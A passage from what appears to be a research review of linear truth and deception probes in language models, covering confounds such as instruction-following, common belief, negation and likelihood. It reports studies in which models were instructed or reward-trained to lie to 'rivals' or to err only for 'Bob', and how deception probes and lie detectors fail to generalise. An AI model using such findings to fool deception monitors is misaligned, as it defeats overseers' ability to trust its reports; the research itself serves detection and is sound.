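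Jayabahu therefore built a harder game in which the model has to work out the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and the overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. Other prompts use "more than" or swap the quantities, so neither the quantities nor the rule alone gives the answer. In a Gemma-2-9B instructed to lie, a linear probe could read both the quantities and the rule perfectly at layers 8 and 16, but the mixed probe for the bit stayed at chance through layer 16 and was perfect by layer 24. A probe fitted on two of the four prompt templates scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on the other two from layer 28 onwards.

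These results make copying an unlikely explanation in the harder game, though a linear probe might still exploit other features of the hidden computation. The model also played poorly, giving allies the right answer on only 73% of trials and rivals a false one on 55%. Three attempts to teach the harder game by reward training failed, so nobody has yet shown a reliably deceptive model in which a probe fitted on ally trials inverts on rival trials when the model had to infer the bit.

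The harder game also gives an example of a planted confound. Jayabahu fitted a probe only on prompts with the rule "more than", where the bit always matches whether the first quantity is larger. From layer 8 onwards, the probe scored 1.000 on new prompts of the same kind. On prompts with the rule reversed, it scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, then 0.939 at layer 28. The probe therefore tracked whether the first quantity was larger at the middle layers, and mostly tracked the bit at layer 28.

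Keeping one probe fixed avoids confusing a change of probe with a change in the network, but this reversal also shows that a fixed probe can track the wrong thing in a new task. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the easy game to the harder one, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model, while probes refitted on the harder game reached 1.000.

### When the labels agree only most of the time

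Many deception probes learn from pairs of prompts, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to lie. Their label is the instruction, while the researcher wants to detect lying. Jayabahu derives how often the two agree when the prompts are equally common and the situation gives the deceptive instruction a lie to request:

γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies when instructed to be honest and when instructed to deceive. A model that always obeys has rates of 0 and 1, so γ = 1 and the labels are perfectly confounded. Across five wordings of the instructions, one Gemma-2-9B model lied on 11.1% of trials with the honest instruction and 86.7% of trials with the deceptive one, which gives γ ≈ 0.88.

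By the same formula, researchers need 25/(1 − γ) trials to obtain 25 disagreement cases on average, which is 500 trials if γ is 0.95 and 2,500 if it is 0.99. A perfectly obedient model produces no disagreement cases. So the more obedient a model is, the harder it is to learn whether a probe detects lying or only the instruction to lie.

### Which direction changes the answer?

A probe can predict the truth well from a direction that the network doesn't use. Jayabahu tested for this by steering, or adding a probe's direction to the activations. The test used rival trials on which the true bit was 1, at layer 32 of the Gemma-2-9B that was instructed to lie. Across the tested strengths, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with the mixed direction and from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted direction, even though the ally-fitted direction predicted the truth less accurately.

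One explanation is that the ally-fitted direction lies closer to the answer the model is about to give. But pushing every trial the same way may just favour the answer "1", which happens to be truthful on these trials. Jayabahu therefore does not claim that either direction is the one the network uses to represent the truth.

### A grammar with adjustable correlations

Mueller and colleagues control the confound more finely, using a grammar they wrote to generate English sentences with four labelled concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. One active, present-tense, positive sentence about science is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." The grammar produced 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences. In the main experiment, they increased the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the training data, but kept all the concepts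 independent in the test data.

The researchers compared probes with sparse autoencoders on two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to express each activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each concept, the researchers took the feature that correlated best with the concept's label on the training data and measured its correlation with the label on the test sentences. For probes, they measured the same correlation using the probe's score. Ideally, the test correlation is high and stays flat as the confound grows.

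The probes were clearly better than the autoencoders at moderate training correlations. Their test correlations held steady until the training correlation reached about 0.5 and then declined, but the probes remained the best method up to 0.9. When Mueller and colleagues correlated past tense with passive voice instead, the probes again did best at first, but their test correlations dropped sharply once the training correlation reached 0.9.

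This pattern matches the two-coordinate example, where a penalty on the weights made a probe neglect rare disagreement cases. Labels still help a lot when these cases are reasonably common, and Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concept to look for.

### What a correlation of 1.0 means

Sparse shift autoencoders, which train on the difference between the activations of two inputs instead of on single activations, seem to do much better under strong confounding. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) introduced the method and proves that it can identify concepts under certain assumptions. Mueller and colleagues report that its test correlations stayed consistent up to a training correlation of 1.0, as the theory predicts. Taken literally, this result would mean that the method separates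 concepts that always coincide, which they say elsewhere in their paper is impossible without further assumptions.

The description of the data does not make clear what 1.0 refers to. In the example given, positive sentences become more common only within science, and sentiment stays uniform in the other domains. Suppose a quarter of the sentences are about science, and that all of these and a third of the rest are positive. The correlation between "science" and "positive" is then 0.58. Adding more positive science sentences could not raise it above 0.82. The values of 0.9 and 1.0 must therefore come from a different mixture of sentences or a different measure.

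If 1.0 means only that every science sentence is positive, the training data still contain positive sentences about news and fantasy, where domain and sentiment disagree. Two news sentences, one positive and one negative, also differ in sentiment but not in domain, and in that case the result is useful but unsurprising.

If 1.0 is a true correlation, a sentence is positive exactly when it is about science. For any two training sentences x and x′,

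science(x′) − science(x) = positive(x′) − positive(x)

so every pair changes both concepts or neither. The pairs cannot supply the missing information, because Mueller and colleagues drew them at random from the same training sentences. Pairs that someone had edited to change only sentiment would be different, since the editor would be adding disagreement cases.

Because "science" and "positive" have identical labels in the training data, their probes are the same. The two concepts are independent in the test data, so the squares of that probe's correlations with them can add up to at most 1, and the average of the two correlations can't exceed about 0.71. The same limit applies to autoencoders if the researchers choose the best feature for each concept on the confounded data. If they choose it on data without the confound, they are using labelled examples in which the two concepts disagree.

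The shift autoencoders' scores could also stay flat more easily because they started well below the probes' scores and had less room to fall. The shift autoencoders also used the final layer, while the other methods used a middle layer, which Mueller and colleagues acknowledge is a confound.

Another possibility is that the activations contain more variation than the labels. Two positive science sentences may differ in how positive they are, and an unsupervised method might use such differences to find separate features for sentiment and subject. Whether it did would depend on its inductive bias, and someone would still need a case where sentiment and subject disagree to tell which feature was which. The result therefore doesn't show that shift pairs can resolve a perfect confound.

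### Separate features, shared effects

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether features that predict concepts separately can be used to control them separately. Most autoencoder features predicted only one concept, but each concept was usually spread over many features, and it took about ten to recover most of the available accuracy. They therefore expected that steering one feature would not affect the other concepts.

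For each concept value, such as "positive" or "past tense", Mueller and colleagues set the best feature to five times its highest activation on the training data. Probes at the final layer, trained on data without the confound, then measured how far this moved the network towards each value. They define selectivity as the size of the effect on the intended value divided by the total size of the effects on the values of other concepts. The table gives the mean selectivity at training correlations of 0.1 and 0.9.

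| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unintended effects together were more than three times as large as the intended one. They were spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical unintended effect was smaller than the intended one but still considerable. Some features were much more selective than average.

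Stronger confounding did not consistently reduce selectivity, so it can't be the main cause of poor selectivity. Interference between features was not the cause either, because when Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98 in every case). A single feature can affect several concepts by itself. Choosing features by their influence on the output instead of their correlation with the input produced larger effects but slightly lower selectivity.

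The experiment steered autoencoder features and did not test probe directions. Even so, it suggests that a direction could predict truth regardless of common belief, on a dataset with every combination of the two, and still change both when added to the activations.

### Models that are wrong only for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) planted known errors in language models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". They did this for eight models and 12 sets of yes/no questions, giving 96 "quirky" models, the largest of which had 12 billion parameters.

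Bob's mistakes follow rules close to those a careless person might use. He says a city is the capital of its region if it is the region's largest city. When checking a sum, he accepts the result only if its first digit is one too high. Unlike in the game with allies and rivals, the untruthful model doesn't simply reverse the truth, because Bob's answers are often right.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts containing "Alice", with her answers as the labels. These labels fit two concepts, the correct answer and the answer that the model is about to give. On Bob's prompts the two come apart whenever his rule gives the wrong answer. The researchers measured the result as the share of a gap in AUROC that a probe recovers:

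share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a final-layer probe trained on Bob's answers in his own prompts, and the ceiling comes from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Their AUROCs averaged 0.53 and 0.89, so recovering 89% of the gap means an AUROC of about 0.85.

In a harder test, probes trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions were applied to the hardest quarter of Bob's. A sum counted as harder if the smaller of its two numbers was larger. The table gives the share recovered in both tests.

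| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy to Bob's hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 66% | 54% |
| Principal component of contrast pairs | 66% | 54% |

All seven methods followed the correct answer more than Bob's. Logistic regression trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap, so the information was available. On a few sets of questions, such as those about capitals, fine-tuning hardly produced Bob's errors, so the share of the gap recovered on those sets is very noisy.

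### The role of the layer and the probe

These figures depend on where the probe reads the network. In the middle layers, logistic regression usually tracked the correct answer on Bob's prompts. In later layers its behaviour was less predictable, and it sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which

AUROC − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC of any layer − 0.5)

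on held-out examples of the kind used for training. The calculation uses no examples from Bob. But they adopted the rule partly because their own results on Bob's prompts favoured the middle layers, so the choice was not independent of the test.

Jayabahu's results follow the same pattern, but with less room for error in choosing a layer. In the reward-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the probe fitted on ally trials ranked the rival trials perfectly only at layers 10 to 13 of 32. Validation on ally trials could not have revealed its collapse at later layers. Using a middle layer is a sensible default that has worked in these models, but it is an inductive bias and not a way to identify truth.

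The two unsupervised methods, Contrast-Consistent Search and the principal-component method, scored lower than the supervised probes, but they rarely followed the model's output on Bob's prompts. An unsupervised probe that did well on Alice's questions usually did well on Bob's too, while a supervised probe could score highly on Alice's and behave quite differently on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues suggest combining the accuracy of supervised probes with the unsupervised methods' tendency to find an answer that doesn't depend on the name.

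Training on questions nobody can label did not cause that preference. Contrast-Consistent Search recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. It was also sensitive to wording: in Mistral 7B, replacing a single prompt format with a mixture of at least ten reduced the share of the gap it recovered from 67% to about zero, while the share for logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

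### Correct, or what Alice would say?

The quirky models separate the correct answer from the model's output, but not from what Alice would say. Alice's training labels were always correct, so these last two concepts agree on every question, including those in Bob's prompts, and a probe that tracks either the correct answer or Alice's answer would get the same score.

The Alice probes may succeed because they detect a representation of what one character says, rather than a special representation of truth. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's prompts. The probes' outputs still tended to match Bob's answers, even though the model was answering as Alice, so the network seems to represent both characters' answers whichever name appears.

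Mallen and colleagues considered a more hopeful possibility, the "Chameleon" hypothesis. It holds that the network represents only the truth, or the beliefs of some typical character, in every context and adjusts this representation to suit the prompt. The results from Bob's probes are evidence against the strictest version of this hypothesis. One way to distinguish the truth from Alice's beliefs would be to make her wrong about some subject and check whether the probe repeats her mistakes.

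### How far planted concepts resemble natural ones

The three studies differ in what they make artificial. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary network has learned tense and sentiment from ordinary text, and only the correlation in the probe's data is artificial. This makes the experiment a good model of a confound in the probe's dataset, but a poor model of one in the network's training text.

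The grammar also introduces a confound. It expresses sentiment by choosing words from lists, such as "brilliant" for positive sentences and "discredited" for negative ones, so "positive" and "contains a word from the positive list" may coincide on every sentence in both the training and test data. In ordinary writing, the two sometimes differ because of irony and negation.

The quirky models learn most of their knowledge in ordinary pretraining, and fine-tuning adds the two characters. Mallen and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may have overwritten some of the network's natural mechanisms, and that the new representations did not have to compete with large amounts of other knowledge for the network's capacity. They think it implausible that a network represents every person's beliefs in every context. It is more plausible that a network represents common belief in every context, and if it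 does, a probe meant to find truth would be more likely to pick up common belief than Bob's rule for adding numbers.

In both the quirky models and the game with rivals, a single word signals the change of behaviour. Natural errors seldom come with such a signal. A model that has learned a popular misconception about antibiotics may repeat it to everyone, and there may be no prompt that reliably gets a true answer. Mallen and colleagues raise a related case, in which a model never uses a mechanism that tracks truth, but its answers are wrong only on questions that people can't check. Their experiments don't cover this case, because the model was trained to give correct answers for Alice.

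Planted behaviour can also turn out differently from what the experimenter intended. Under Jayabahu's original rewards, lying to everyone earned 0.25 points per trial on average and telling everyone the truth lost 0.5. Only one of four model families learned to lie only to rivals. Two others gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time because the bit was random. Their overall deception rate of 50% made it look as if they had partly learned to lie, until Jayabahu counted the trials with each value of the bit separately.

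Evidence from less artificial settings is mixed. Jayabahu cites a study in which probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on unseen strategic deception. In another study, reward training on coding tasks reduced the average score of deception probes outside their training domain to 0.376 across four models, although nobody had trained the models to evade the probes. This score was below chance, as in the game, but Jayabahu does not claim that the cause is the same.

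Failures in these artificial settings carry over to other settings more easily than successes. Two probes with perfect validation scores but opposite rankings are enough to refute the claim that validation establishes what a probe measures. When a probe recovers the right concept, its success may depend on short answers, a fixed format or an unusually strong planted feature. Mallen and colleagues propose a harder version of their test, in which a model learns from human feedback with real labelling errors and no name in the prompt indicates which labels are wrong.

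## Testing a trained probe on inputs where truth and its rivals differ

Researchers usually ask what a probe tracks only after training it. They can then test it, without retraining it, on labelled inputs where truth and a particular rival take different values. This needs fewer labels than retraining, because researchers use the labelled inputs only to score the probe. It also doesn't involve planting a concept in the network, so the results concern concepts that the network learned by itself.

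### What a pass rules out

If truth and a rival disagree on a fraction d of the test inputs, a probe that perfectly tracks the rival labels a fraction 1 − d of them correctly. If d is zero, the probe gets a perfect score, no matter how much the test inputs differ from the training data.

Many out-of-distribution tests have this weakness. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on all but one topic and tested them on the one left out. At the last layer of LLaMA-30b, accuracy ranged from 72% for animals and companies to 97% for capital cities. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons between numbers, and in their two larger models these probes correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations. This transfer rules out rivals that apply only to numbers, but it does not show whether the probes track truth or common belief, because hardly anyone who has a view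 on these statements gets them wrong.

Passing a test may also provide only limited evidence that a probe tracks truth, because probes that track rival concepts can pass it too. A researcher might start by giving a 20% chance to the probe tracking truth, 20% to common belief, 20% to a concept that ignores the word "not", and 40% to concepts nobody has listed. If the probe passes a test on negated sentences that rules out only the concept that ignores "not", the chances for truth and common belief each rise to 25%, and the chance for unlisted concepts rises to 50%. Further tests can eliminate more rivals, provided that the researcher uses the same probe at the same layer each time. After refitting the probe, the researcher has to repeat all the tests.

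### What a failure can mean

A probe may fail because it was tracking a rival all along. It may also fail because the network encodes truth differently in the new setting, so that a direction that used to indicate truth no longer does.

Sturgeon and colleagues give a clear case of a changed encoding. They trained a truth probe on plain sentences and tested it on held-out sentences formatted as chat messages. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probe still had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56, but it fell to chance at layers 24 to 30. The chat format does not change whether a sentence is true or whether people believe it, so a confound with common belief cannot explain the drop.

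If labels are available in the new setting, two further fits can narrow down the cause.

| Probe fitted in the new setting | One probe fitted in both settings | Likely cause of the original failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The network does not represent truth there, or not in a form that a linear probe can read |
| Works | Fails | Truth lies along different directions in the two settings |
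| Works | Works | The original training data did not single out the direction that works in both |

The new examples used in these fits may contain confounds of their own. The test labels can also be wrong, which is a serious risk when the concept is as hard to define as lying.

### Negation

The best-known failure of a truth probe came in Levinstein and Herrmann's 2023 test on negated sentences. They inserted "not" into statements such as "The earth orbits the sun". The table gives the probes' accuracy on scientific facts not seen in training, on negated facts, and on negated facts after more training. The additional training data included the same facts without "not" and 550 negated statements about companies.

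| Layer of LLaMA-30b | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| Fourth from last | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| Eighth from last | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |

A probe unaffected by "not" would get about 17% of the negated facts right at the last layer (1 − 0.826), so these probes did respond to the word, though far too weakly. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. The disappointing results after more training are weaker evidence, because negated sentences made up only about 3% of the enlarged training set, and training can fit rare examples poorly.

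Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024). On their account, true and false statements separate along two directions. One indicates truth whether or not the sentence contains a negation. The other indicates truth in sentences without a negation and falsehood in sentences with one. With t equal to 1 for true and −1 for false, and p equal to 1 for sentences without "not" and −1 for sentences with it, a simple version is

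h = (g·t, k·t·p)

Here g and k are the strengths of the two features. The product t·p is the truth value the sentence would have with "not" removed. For "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which is true, t·p is −1, because Paris and Australia don't belong together. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a feature of this kind, which they called "close association".

In a training set without negations, p is always 1, so t and t·p are perfectly confounded. The difference-in-means probe then points along (g, k). If it gives true sentences without "not" a score of 1, it gives true sentences with "not" a score of

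s = (g² − k²) / (g² + k²)

This is the formula from the two-coordinate network, with association in place of common belief. The probe classifies negated sentences correctly if g is larger than k, and gets them backwards if k is larger.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both features at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the association feature explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general feature about 10%. If the two directions are perpendicular, the formula gives (10 − 38)/(10 + 38) ≈ −0.6. Probes trained on sentences without "not" did rank negated sentences almost perfectly backwards at layers 4 to 10, with an AUROC near 0. At layer 12, each feature explained about 33%, so the formula gives 0. In deeper layers, the general feature dominated and the probes worked on negated sentences.

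Layer 12 is the one that Bürger and colleagues analysed, so Poulis and colleagues regard the two-dimensional picture as one stage of a transition rather than a general fact about how networks represent truth. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In its early layers, sentences about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions. These directions then became roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they lined up.

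### Was the probe or the network at fault?

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* disputes Levinstein and Herrmann's diagnosis and attributes probe failures to the network. The paper trained four kinds of probe on sentences without "not" and tested them on the negations, across six topics and eight Llama models. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the kind of probe made little difference. The paper infers that simple probes are good enough and that less capable models lack a consistent representation of truth.

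The pattern across models is informative, but the paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. It also used activations from only one layer per model, layer 12 or 13 in all the models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two features are equally strong at layer 12, so some of these failures might have disappeared a few layers later. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since the layer used for the 70B models, 33 of 80, is at a similar relative depth.

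In the two-feature picture, the disagreement about what is at fault is partly about how to describe the network. One description is that the network has two features with fixed directions and the probe read a blend of them. Another is that the direction of truth changes from (g, k) in sentences without "not" to (g, −k) in sentences with it. Both descriptions fit the same activations. In practice, a researcher needs one direction that works for both kinds of sentence, and (1, 0) does so whenever g is above zero. The researcher can find it by including negations in the training data. When Marks and Tegmark added negated sentences about cities to their training set, their probes got better at negated Spanish translations, though none of the added sentences mentioned Spanish.

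Other failures seem to occur because the layer being probed lacks the necessary information. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", and sums with up to three operations. Even probes trained on these tasks became accurate only in much later layers than probes for simple facts. At a middle layer, the network may not have computed the answer yet, in which case no probe could detect it there. Prompting the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the directions that the probes found, and could improve their transfer to other factual tasks.

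None of these tests bears on common belief, which "not" reverses along with truth.

### Likelihood

For a network trained to predict text, the likelihood of a sentence is an obvious rival to truth. Negation helps to separate the two because it reverses their correlation, both for sentences about cities and for the Spanish translations. The correlation between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave to a sentence was 0.85 for the city sentences and −0.63 for their negations. A probe that tracked likelihood would therefore do well on the city sentences and badly on their negations.

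Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on likelihood and tested them on truth. They collected 10,000 texts that made no factual claim and ended with either the token that LLaMA-13B ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. Probes trained to tell these endings apart were accurate on the Spanish translations, where likely sentences tend to be true, but did worse than chance on datasets where likely sentences tend to be false.

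Together, the two results are good evidence that the larger models contain information about truth beyond the likelihood of the next word. They don't rule out other kinds of likelihood, such as how often people assert the content of a sentence, in whatever words. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" ends with a probable word, but few writers would assert it. A probe that tracked how often people assert something could pass both tests. This rival is very close to common belief, and separating it from truth requires testing the probe on false statements that people often assert.

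### Beliefs of past eras

Historical errors are a convenient source of such statements because their labels are no longer in dispute. Sturgeon and colleagues used a language model to write 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 characters (ten historical figures and five typical people of some era). They mainly compare falsehoods the character would have believed with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. All of these statements are false, so truth can't explain a difference in score between the two groups.

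They trained the truth probe on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's simple statements and rescaled it so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. In a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to play the characters, falsehoods the characters believed scored 0.43, and statements that were both true and accepted at the time scored 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the score of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, so they must also have scored well above ordinary falsehoods in the original model.

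The falsehoods in the comparison group, which the characters would have rejected, also scored around 0.43, so that score is unlikely to be a compromise between truth and past belief. The probe apparently scores old scientific and historical claims of any kind as less false than "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may capture a different property when the falsehoods sound plausible.

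They also fitted a second probe to separate the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones. Its direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth direction, which they take as evidence that endorsement and truth are distinct properties. This counts against the idea that the truth probe was mostly detecting past belief, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Two random directions in this model's 8,192-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.01, so one would expect a value near zero from two unrelated probes. Perpendicular directions can also give identical scores, as in the two-coordinate network, where the pure truth probe and the pure belief probe are at right angles but agree on every training example.

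Role-play had a small effect in the direction of the character's beliefs. For all 15 characters, when a prompt told the model to be that character, the scores of falsehoods the character believed fell less than those of matched falsehoods. The network's weights and the probe did not change. Either the network's own assessment moved slightly towards the character's, or the probe partly measures what the current character would accept.

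Deeper training made these explanations harder to tell apart. Open Character Training, a method that teaches a model a written description of a character, rotated the truth direction to an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original. A probe refitted after this training gave lower scores to modern truths that the character's era had rejected, but the original probe did not. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour, and found that the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. This supports the refitted probe's result, although a model can deny a statement without representing it as false.

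The larger limitation is that the study can separate truth from what Darwin's contemporaries believed, but not from what people believe today. For example, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, and few people today believe it, so a probe that tracked current belief would give it a low score, as a truth probe would.

The missing comparison needs misconceptions that people still hold. For example, "Antibiotics kill viruses", which most Americans failed to reject in 1988, could be matched with a falsehood that nobody believes, such as "Antibiotics set broken bones". Present belief would be a good explanation of the probe's scores if many misconceptions scored like true statements, and a poor one if they scored like their matched falsehoods. The researcher would also have to check that the network has the correct information, because misconceptions would also score like true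 statements if the network had learned only the misconceptions.

### What a speaker in the text believes

In a dataset of isolated sentences, a statement's truth and its truth according to the surrounding text coincide, because there is no surrounding text. They can differ when a speaker has just said something false. Schouten and colleagues tested this with premises and answers drawn from school science questions. A typical prompt contains a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, then a claim that the statement "New York is in the northern hemisphere" is either "correct" or "incorrect", and finally a proposed answer.

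The premises are true, so a prompt that calls one "incorrect" is wrong. If the network used only what it learned in training, the prompt's label for the premise would make no difference. If the network treated every statement in the prompt as true, calling a supporting premise incorrect should never make the answer more likely than it was without the premise. The table gives the average probability that the proposed answer is correct, according to a logistic-regression probe at layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. The probe was trained on prompts without premises.

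| | Premises support the answer | Premises contradict the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt calls them correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Prompt calls them incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| No premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The scores fit neither pattern. Calling a supporting premise incorrect lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.59, so the probe responds to more than the network's prior knowledge. The score stayed above 0.50, however, so the false claim in the prompt did not fully override that knowledge. In a comparison of two versions of the model OLMo-7B, the later layers of the version trained to follow instructions depended more on claims in the prompt.

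An unrelated premise moved the same probe's score 0.9 times as much, on average, as a relevant one. Training on prompts that contained premises lowered this ratio to about 0.6 for the best logistic-regression probe. Part of the change in score after a false claim may therefore reflect the presence of extra text rather than truth or the speaker's belief.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* suggests why a network might mix truth with the reliability of the text. It describes a one-layer network trained on texts that grouped true statements with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true statements from false ones along a line, because this helped it predict whether the next statement would be true. Such a feature is useful as a sign of how reliable the text is. When the input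 is a single sentence, its truth is the only evidence of the text's reliability, so the two concepts coincide. They would differ for a true sentence that follows several false ones.

Networks can evidently represent a character's belief separately from the facts. Schouten and colleagues describe earlier work with short stories whose main character may be mistaken about something. Linear probes could read both the character's belief and the actual state of affairs from the same activations. A truth probe could therefore realistically be detecting what a speaker believes instead of what is true, so it is worth including characters who are wrong in any test of one.

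### Lying and misleading

People who want a lie detector usually want to catch deception, and a speaker can deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of Mr. Bronston, who was asked in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replied that his company had once had one, which hid the fact that he had had one too. Misleading truths like this are cases where the labels "false" and "deceptive" differ.

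Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that was not false. For a question about what a hippopotamus eats, the misleading answer was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey such as antelope and zebras. When asked to choose the misleading answer and shown two examples, Gemma-2-9b-IT picked it for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 67, while Mistral-7B-Instruct did no better than chance.

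The probes were logistic regressions trained on about 3,700 true and false statements. Berger trained one version on the statements alone and another on the same statements as answers to a question, then tested each in the format it was trained on. The table gives the percentage of answers that each probe flagged as false.

| Model and training format | Misleading but not false | False | Honest |
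|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, statements alone | 53.6 | 83.5 | 22.7 |
| Llama, dialogues | 74.2 | 83.5 | 7.2 |
| Gemma, statements alone | 47.4 | 83.5 | 17.5 |
| Gemma, dialogues | 63.9 | 80.4 | 5.2 |
| Mistral, statements alone | 56.7 | 79.4 | 27.8 |
| Mistral, dialogues | 82.5 | 64.9 | 18.6 |

When trained on statements alone, all three probes flagged lies significantly more often than misleading answers. Berger concludes that a truth probe is an unreliable detector of deception, which seems right. Training on dialogues narrowed the gap, and Berger suggests that the probes trained this way may have learned to detect deceptiveness as well as falsehood.

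The same numbers also cast doubt on whether the probes detect truth. The misleading answers are as true as the honest ones, yet the Llama probe flagged 54% of them and only 23% of the honest ones. It cannot have detected the deception, because in this format its input included the sentence about predators but not the question about hippopotamuses, and the sentence is not misleading by itself. A likelier explanation is that the misleading answers, which Berger wrote by hand, differ from the training statements in style or in how certain the network is about them.

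In the dialogue format, the probe could also have learned "answers the question correctly" instead of "true", because every true statement in the training dialogues correctly answered the question before it. A probe that flagged everything except correct answers would flag a remark about predators, which is true but doesn't answer the question. It would also flag a harmless change of subject, so it would be useful to add harmless but irrelevant replies to the test.

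*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that lie detectors also transfer poorly between kinds of lie. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open models in 12 settings. In some settings, the model contradicted a fact it had stated when asked neutrally. In others, it denied an ability it had or agreed with a user's mistake. Instead of training probes, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie.

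Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie that appeared in training. On new kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Combining several kinds of lie in training did not help. A detector trained on models that falsely claimed they could not read pictures made of text characters did transfer to models that deliberately played bad chess. Both settings involve pretended inability, so Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned the surface form of each setting.

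They offer three explanations. A model that follows a hint may have no access to the real cause of its answer, in which case the information the detector needs is missing. Some apparent lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with whatever the user says, so a detector can fit the labels by recognising agreement. Finally, a model playing a company's spokesman may hold different beliefs while it plays the part, in which case its statements would not be lies and the labels would be wrong. This last explanation is hard to dismiss, because about a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case.

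It is therefore unclear how much of the failure on new kinds of lie is due to the detectors, but the low scores show that a score of 0.95 on familiar lies is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that probes on activations might do better, but they did not test any.

### Training classifiers to disagree

All these tests require someone to think of a rival first. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a method that searches for rivals automatically. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from a wider range, on which the candidate concepts differ. In their running example, every cow in the labelled photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could fit the labels perfectly by recognising either the animal or the background. These two classifiers would give different answers on unlabelled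 photographs of cows in the desert.

The method trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Its loss has three parts:

total loss = (errors on labelled data) + λ₁ × (mutual information between heads on unlabelled data) + λ₂ × (penalty for lopsided predictions)

The first part makes every head fit the labels. The last discourages a head from giving almost all the unlabelled inputs the same label. The middle part makes the heads differ, using mutual information, which measures how much one prediction reveals about another:

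I = Σ P(y₁, y₂) · log₂[P(y₁, y₂) / (P(y₁) · P(y₂))]

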